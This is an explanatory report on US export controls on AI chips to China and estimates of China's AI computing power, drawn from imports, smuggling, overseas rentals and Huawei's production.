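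China's influence in published research hasn't yet given it the strongest models. One reason is money. Lynch reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, though that figure leaves out Chinese state funds. If publishing more papers eventually leads to better models, it will probably be by training researchers. Students learn to do research by writing papers, and China now trains more of the field's leading researchers than any other country and keeps a growing share of them. But those researchers also need chips to run their experiments.

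## How United States export controls on AI chips work

The US government stops Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted how many they can rent in other countries. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, has revised them repeatedly since 2022, often because companies had found a legal way around the previous version. The controls now cover more than they did, but some have loosened. A Chinese company has a reasonable chance of getting a licence for Nvidia's H200 in 2026, whereas it had almost none in 2024.

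BIS says the controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The rules on buying depend on how powerful a chip is, where it is going and who will use it. The rules on making chips cover the machines in chip factories and the memory used in AI processors.

### How powerful a chip is

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), trillions of operations per second times bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

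TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which the H100 reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but BIS doesn't count that. The H100 is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives nearly the same score for both. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed on longer numbers.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just over the threshold at 4,992. BIS also calculates a chip's performance density by dividing its TPP by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. Without the density rule, a manufacturer could sell small chips that each fell below 4,800 for the buyer to combine into a powerful processor. Less powerful chips can fall into what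 Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "grey zone", where the seller has to notify BIS before exporting.

TPP leaves out memory. A processor running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data, so faster memory can make it more useful without raising its TPP. The table uses the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | US licence policy for China |
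|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason to grant it. Case-by-case review has no such presumption, which gives the government of the day a lot of discretion.

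### Where it is going and who will use it

BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Exporters need a licence to send a controlled chip to any of these destinations.

The chip also needs a licence, wherever it is going, if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of these places. An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese for this purpose. Without this test, a Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by buying chips through an office abroad.

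The Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence even for goods that other buyers in the same country can get freely. BIS added 13 Chinese organisations to it in October 2023, according to Mondaq, and 140 entities in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A listed company can easily evade the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that extension weeks later as part of the trade truce with China. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless renewed.

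Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and American export law generally doesn't cover goods that an American company neither makes nor ships. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to a foreign-made product if its manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a factory with American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so BIS can control the chips that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer as well as those it makes for Nvidia. TSMC has good reason to comply because it needs more of these machines. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a controlled chip stays under American law even after it is built into a foreign server.

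### Chipmaking tools and memory

Restrictions on finished chips achieve little in the long run if China can make equally good ones. In October 2022 BIS therefore began to require licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. For processors, the rule covered factories working at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. These figures are names for generations of technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced. BIS also barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence, so the factories lost access to American engineers who could install and repair their machines.

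The United States can't control chipmaking tools on its own, because ASML is based in the Netherlands and Japanese companies make other equipment that is hard to replace. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions on less advanced tools in 2023, and BIS extended its own list that October, apparently to match them, according to Mondaq.

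In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Huawei could design a processor and have it made in China, but it still needed foreign memory. The same package added two foreign direct product rules, one for chipmaking equipment made abroad and one for goods going to certain listed factories. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry. The second aim goes further than denying China particular weapons, and it makes Beijing's complaint that the United States is trying to contain it harder to dismiss.

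### Rules and workarounds, 2022 to 2025

Before October 2022, American controls on AI chips depended mostly on who the buyer was. A Chinese company that wasn't on the Entity List and had no known military role could buy the best chips available. The rule issued that month restricted chips by their specifications, but only if they both had a high processing score and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

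Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that it could legally sell in China. They had the same processing power but slower connections between chips. Slower connections make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly compensate with better software, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. BIS removed connection speed as a criterion and added performance density, so chipmakers could no longer exempt a chip by slowing its connections. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries and introduced the headquarters test, both to address purchases through other countries.

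The H20 was Nvidia's next chip for China. The lower band of the 2023 rule began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the performance density was at least 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below both limits. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good for running models, though poor for training them. Nvidia complied with the law, as companies are supposed to, but limits based on processing power did not capture much of the H20's usefulness for running models.

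In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The administration didn't have to change the general thresholds, because BIS can notify a company individually that a product needs a licence, which is much faster than writing a rule. In July the administration reversed the decision and said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with a national security purpose, because giving the government a share of the revenue doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose.

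### The Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. Its officials worried that Chinese companies might smuggle chips out of countries that imported many of them and had weak controls, or rent the chips there. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced a control on the weights of some advanced closed models, since a company that obtains the weights doesn't need the chips that trained them.

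The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could import freely. China and other countries under an arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would get a default allowance, and could earn up to twice that amount by making security commitments to Washington. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts the default allowance at 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders needed no licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for these as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

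Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. American companies and several allies had objected strongly. Countries such as Switzerland faced a cap even though they had done nothing to suggest that they would pass chips to China.

BIS took eighteen months to produce the replacement it had promised for the Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, lawyers couldn't be sure which older requirements still applied, because the rule had rewritten some of them. For example, they didn't know whether the headquarters test still covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that it did, and that the requirement dated from November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The guidance dealt with chips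 that a subsidiary acquired, but didn't settle whether a Chinese company could rent chips owned by someone else.

### Selling China older chips

In January 2026 BIS put into law the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200. Under the rule (BIS, 2026), officials review an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, AMD's competitor to the H200, falls just under both limits. One improvement is that BIS now considers memory bandwidth, which it did not do when the H20 appeared.

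Sales of a given chip to China can't exceed 50 per cent of the volume sold to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that American buyers won't face a shortage, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported. Because the cap is a share of American sales, it allows the most exports of the models that have sold best in America, which are often the ones developers find most useful.

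China can decline to buy the chips that the United States allows to be exported. In an interview on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that there had been few orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

President Trump describes the policy as selling China only "older chips". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he has suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, could go on sale there in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If later administrations follow that principle, the controls will keep the American chips China can buy a few years behind, but they won't permanently limit how powerful those chips can be. A few years may seem enough to someone who expects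 AI to reach a decisive threshold soon, but for anyone who expects a long competition, the policy is much weaker than the one in force in 2024.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The largest remaining gap was renting computing power. A company in Shanghai can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. No chip enters China, and the Chinese company never owns one. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether this included providing the chips' computing power as a service, and many companies concluded that it did not. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and connects their rise with demand from China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves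 to block China from indirect access* reports that American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, for potential violations of the export controls.

BIS released its answer, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. Anyone who sends controlled chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau. It doesn't matter where the data centre is or who owns it. For H100s, the limit works out as

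12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, rounds this to 750, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips". The figures are consistent, since roughly 330 B200s would reach the same total.

*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold notably low and points out that it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a company import without a licence. It is also far below the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that developers use to train a frontier model, but it still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. That training run would take about five months on 758 chips of the same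 speed.

Data centres networked to work as a single unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. This would be little help in training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the company could run a finished model on them for many separate users. Lawyers interpret the limit differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to what a data centre provides to a restricted company, whereas WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at the site. On the second reading, ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit.

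The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If an operator in Malaysia bought them for Japanese customers and later wants to rent more than the limit to Chinese customers, it needs a licence for the change of use. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A customer from a permitted country can also trigger the licence requirement by training models for a Chinese company.

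A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips' intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but BIS's summary lists only the first five. BIS also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing under the export rules.

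There are two main exemptions. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need the five-country licence, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. American cloud companies are still subject to the limit on Chinese customers. The second exemption covers data centres whose computing power Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must report the arrangement, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent chips beyond the limit to choose which products to show people, but not to run a chatbot that answers their questions.

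The rule also tightens supervision of chip factories, because a Chinese company might get AI processors made in Taiwan by ordering them through a design firm in another country. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were meant for AI data centres unless the factory could show otherwise. It has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a higher-risk country. Holland & Knight note that the change could immediately disrupt Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

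Under its official text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) both confirm this date, although the Korea Times reported that the rule took effect on 16 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

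BIS will review applications for data centres case by case. A data centre abroad that wants to rent B200s to a Chinese company therefore doesn't face the presumption of denial that the company would face if it tried to buy them. Officials may refuse nearly all of these applications anyway. If they don't, the rule will work more like a registration system than a ban, though Washington would still learn far more than it knows now about who uses American chips.

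### Doubts about the law and reactions to it

BIS may not have the authority to do all of this. It used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its officials thought they needed a new law. BIS can answer that the new rule regulates the chips, which it clearly has power over, and attaches a condition to their use. That argument is stronger for a new shipment than for a data centre that bought its chips legally years ago. Under the rule, such a data centre must get a licence or "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale couldn't identify an existing prohibition that the licence would lift.

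BIS also maintains that some rentals were illegal all along, because a chip was exported "for" a Chinese company if that company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deals contestable. A supplier that followed the common interpretation in 2024 could reasonably object that it was not told otherwise until 2026.

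Congress could remove the doubt about remote access by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 but the Senate hasn't. According to The Korea Times, other proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. Any of these proposals that haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

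The administration was divided. The BIS announcement (2026) says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for BIS to publish about its own regulation. The Los Angeles Times reports in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* that Bessent had pushed for the rule for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, favoured fewer restrictions. Companies can't assume that the policy is settled. On 20 November Trump said that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres abroad at all, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The rule published the day before exempts those companies from the five-country licence, and nobody has explained how to reconcile the two.

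China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that export controls were not negotiable.

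## How much AI computing power China has, and whether the controls limit it

At the start of 2026, Chinese companies could probably use 2.5 to 3 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, counting chips they rented abroad. That was about an eighth of the world total. American export controls have very likely kept the figure well below what it would have been. They have also pushed Chinese buyers toward Huawei, which so far can't make nearly enough chips to make up the shortfall.

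### Four sources of compute

Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI computing power, so researchers estimate each source of it separately. The table's smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI, and the rest come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Source | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
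| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate is lower, which brings its total to 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much compute Chinese developers need to train their models and serve their users. That calculation gives a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, so the two estimates agree only if one assumes that the country uses 20 per cent of its capacity at any time. At 40 per cent, the total would be 1.4 million.

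Legal imports are the most certain of the four, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Nvidia's H20s make up nearly half of the legal total. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because that unit measures processing power. By memory speed, which often matters more for running models, they equal about 1.8 million H100s. China is therefore better supplied for running models than for training them.

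### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed study of smuggled chips. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, to show how much the total varies. Every smuggled chip has to leave legitimate trade and then reach a buyer in China, so the researchers simulated these two stages separately and compared the results.

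The first simulation starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left for China in 2024 and 2025. The researchers lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. Their central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

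The second simulation multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, and the interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two sets of results gives 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025.

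The combined interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces error if their mistakes are unrelated, but both of these rely on journalism and include some of the same cases. Other estimates don't add much independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk built its figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 on that estimate, and Epoch modelled its dealer simulation on the same work.

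Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in Epoch's smuggling cases, the difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as countries recording goods in transit differently. Still, so large a gap with one country makes the bottom of Epoch's range look unlikely.

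### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch's median for smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's compute and about a third of China's. Those two proportions imply China's share of the world total, leaving out capacity rented abroad:

3 per cent ÷ 1/3 = 9 per cent

Epoch says the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal a quarter of what China imported legally or produced, so legal imports and domestic production come to about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled gives nearly 1.9 million, out of a world total of about 22 million. Across Epoch's interval for smuggling, China's share would be between 7 and 13 per cent. With Stanford HAI's lower world total of 17 million, the central estimate of China's share would be 11 per cent.

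*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15 per cent and the United States about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset. These shares cover only the machines in that dataset and date from a year before the 9 per cent figure, so the difference between 15 and 9 per cent doesn't show that China lost ground.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reportedly gives very different figures, with China holding 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States 31 per cent.

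China's official totals for its own capacity look reasonable. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured on 16-bit numbers. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

788 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) = about 797,000 H100-equivalents

An official speech that a reader of ChinaTalk pointed out gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that also refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the independent estimates for chips inside China. (The total doubled in six months, and the market research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 exaflops, so officials may have widened the definition.)

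The 39 per cent share relies on too low a total for the rest of the world. If China's 1,590 exaflops were 39 per cent of the world's capacity, the world would have about 4.1 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of what chip sales imply. The United States would have 1.3 million, only slightly more than the roughly 1.2 million that ChinaTalk thinks Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Using an earlier, smaller Chinese total would make the implied American figure even smaller.

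Several choices of method could produce this result. American companies don't report their capacity to any government, so a count of publicly disclosed machines will miss most of it. The count might include Nvidia's chips but leave out those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Counting by location would assign an American company's data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia. Mixing speeds measured at different bit lengths could also change the ranking. Without the institute's method, it is impossible to say which of these explains the 39 per cent, but the figure is not good evidence that China has more AI compute than the United States.

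### Capacity rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider, and says Chinese customers have reserved much of South-east Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. But cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

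King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the compute China rents at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute cloud companies have available to rent after supplying American laboratories, so it is a ceiling rather than an estimate. The lower figure adds up the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

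ChinaTalk has since lowered its estimate of how much China depends on rented chips. In April it thought they made up more than a third of China's compute. By November, its article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at about a fifth. According to the article, data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If the rented total is now around 1.2 million, it was probably nearer 500,000 at the start of the year, half of ChinaTalk's April estimate.

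Rented chips provide a fifth of China's AI computing power, but ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Their share of this training compute is higher because they are newer and are installed in larger clusters.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that dependence to grow. It forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting abroad and another 7 per cent through smuggling, according to the Straits Times. ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that China's total would rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million. American-designed chips would provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

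These percentages imply a large volume of legal imports. Subtracting the rented and smuggled shares from 65 per cent leaves about 26 per cent, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which is five times what China had legally imported by early 2026. The institute seems to have expected China to buy H200s in bulk, which it hasn't done. The smuggling figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, the institute thinks smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's current supply. A fifth of the current 4.6 million is 920,000, but 7 per cent of the forecast 8.8 million is only 620,000, even though smuggled chips stay in the country. The two shares may come from different versions of the forecast. The institute made the forecast before the November rule, so it is now more useful for estimating how much supply the rule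 could take away.

### What Chinese companies can make

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count, with about 1.25 million chips equivalent to 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, came next with 470,000 chips, but these are much weaker and are equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Cambricon, a Beijing company that specialises in AI chips, had sold about 170,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s.

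Many of these chips were Chinese mainly in design. According to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), TSMC made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for Huawei's AI chips despite the controls. All the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count contain about that many dies, though Huawei must have lost some of TSMC's in assembly and replaced them with Chinese ones. Much of the high-bandwidth memory came from South Korea. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this memory before American controls on it took effect.

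In a separate study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the memory each chip uses.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
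| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from the stockpile or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million use high-bandwidth memory that China made itself, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has begun making HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

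The usable share of a factory's output is its yield. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch's example, a factory that gets a 70 per cent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would get only 12 per cent on a die of 800. Huawei cut its AI dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres for 2026, which at that defect rate would roughly double the yield, from 18 to 35 per cent. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman put the yield at SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, below 50 per cent, against 90 per cent for TSMC on the same generation of technology.

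SMIC can still make many dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. For now, memory limits Huawei more than dies do.

Epoch compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is about 200 times Huawei's. In 2028, the projected ratio is about 100. China will have much more memory by then, which reduces Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but Huawei's processors will be further behind, so Nvidia will get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch expects Huawei to produce 12 to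 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. Still, 12 million would be more than four times all the computing power China could use in early 2026.

Market shares make China look more self-sufficient than these quantities do. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, leaving nearly 80 per cent to Chinese suppliers, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. The bank UBS puts the Chinese share of AI processors at only 40 per cent in 2025, rising to nearly 90 per cent in 2028. The two firms are evidently measuring different things, with TrendForce perhaps counting servers and UBS the value of chips. Shares of sales inside China also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

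China's plentiful electricity is of limited help while chips are this scarce. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Nvidia's B200 does about twice as many calculations as Huawei's 910C for the same energy, and a country with spare power can accept that. But if each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 draws 700 watts, as a 910C does, together they need only about one gigawatt. The United States expects to have 56 gigawatts of data centres by the end of the year. Electricity will become a real advantage for China if its chip output grows tenfold and American developers are still waiting for grid connections.

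### Why China bought few H200s

The bulk sales of H200s that McGuire warned about haven't happened. According to AI Central, Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that by April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the chip to China.

Beijing was the main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in China. Soon after Washington cleared the chip, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it. Buyers also couldn't meet both governments' conditions, because the United States required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. Beijing later let a few companies buy limited numbers, The Korea Times reports, but Nvidia still took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of the year. Washington was a smaller obstacle, reportedly capping licences at 75,000 chips per customer.

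ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk. The chips would have roughly doubled the compute China rents abroad. Hindustan Times reports that a large number of H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could gradually let them into the mainland.

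Beijing seems to have accepted a worse chip shortage to guarantee customers for Huawei. When the Institute for Progress argued against the H200 sales, it noted that Huawei didn't plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved its next chip, which should have roughly the same processing power as the H200, forward to early 2027. If Huawei meets that date, Beijing will have given up about a year of access to better chips, though Huawei will still have far fewer chips to sell than Nvidia.

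### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

The controls could both help and limit Huawei. Restrictions on buying Nvidia's chips send customers and money to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory limit what it can make with that money. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are praised one month and blamed the next partly because nobody has defined success, and proposes judging them by compute.

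Chinese companies are paying more than the normal price for chips, looking for them abroad, and delaying products when access tightens, as would be expected if the controls have slowed China. Smuggled chips resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. Sources cited by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* say that Z.ai's next model may slip into 2027, and that Moonshot could go from a major release every six months to more than a year between them if it loses all its overseas compute. Some of this is prediction, and companies can blame chip controls for delays that have other causes. American laboratories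 have also been blocking distillation of their models, which could slow the same companies.

A rough calculation suggests that the controls may have reduced the computing power in China by more than half. China provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. A fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would be more than 4 million H100-equivalents, and China had less than half of that on its own territory. The true reduction could be much smaller, because Nvidia's revenue includes chips for video games and American companies' spending on AI has grown far faster than Chinese companies'.

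If the controls have sped up substitution, Chinese chipmakers should be gaining customers and producing more than they otherwise would. They have certainly gained customers. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened, and that some now run popular models. Alibaba says it will increasingly train its Qwen models on its own chips. But a ban on foreign chips raises the domestic share even if domestic production stays the same. If a country buys 900 foreign chips and 100 domestic ones, then loses access to the foreign ones, its domestic share rises from 10 to 100 per cent.

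Output is a better test, and Huawei's has grown quickly, from a reported 200,000 910B chips in 2024 to 800,000 AI chips in 2025. McGuire had called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, as it was twice the highest public estimate at the time. People who support the controls have underestimated Huawei before. But much of that growth came from foreign dies and memory, and Huawei can't count on either in the future.

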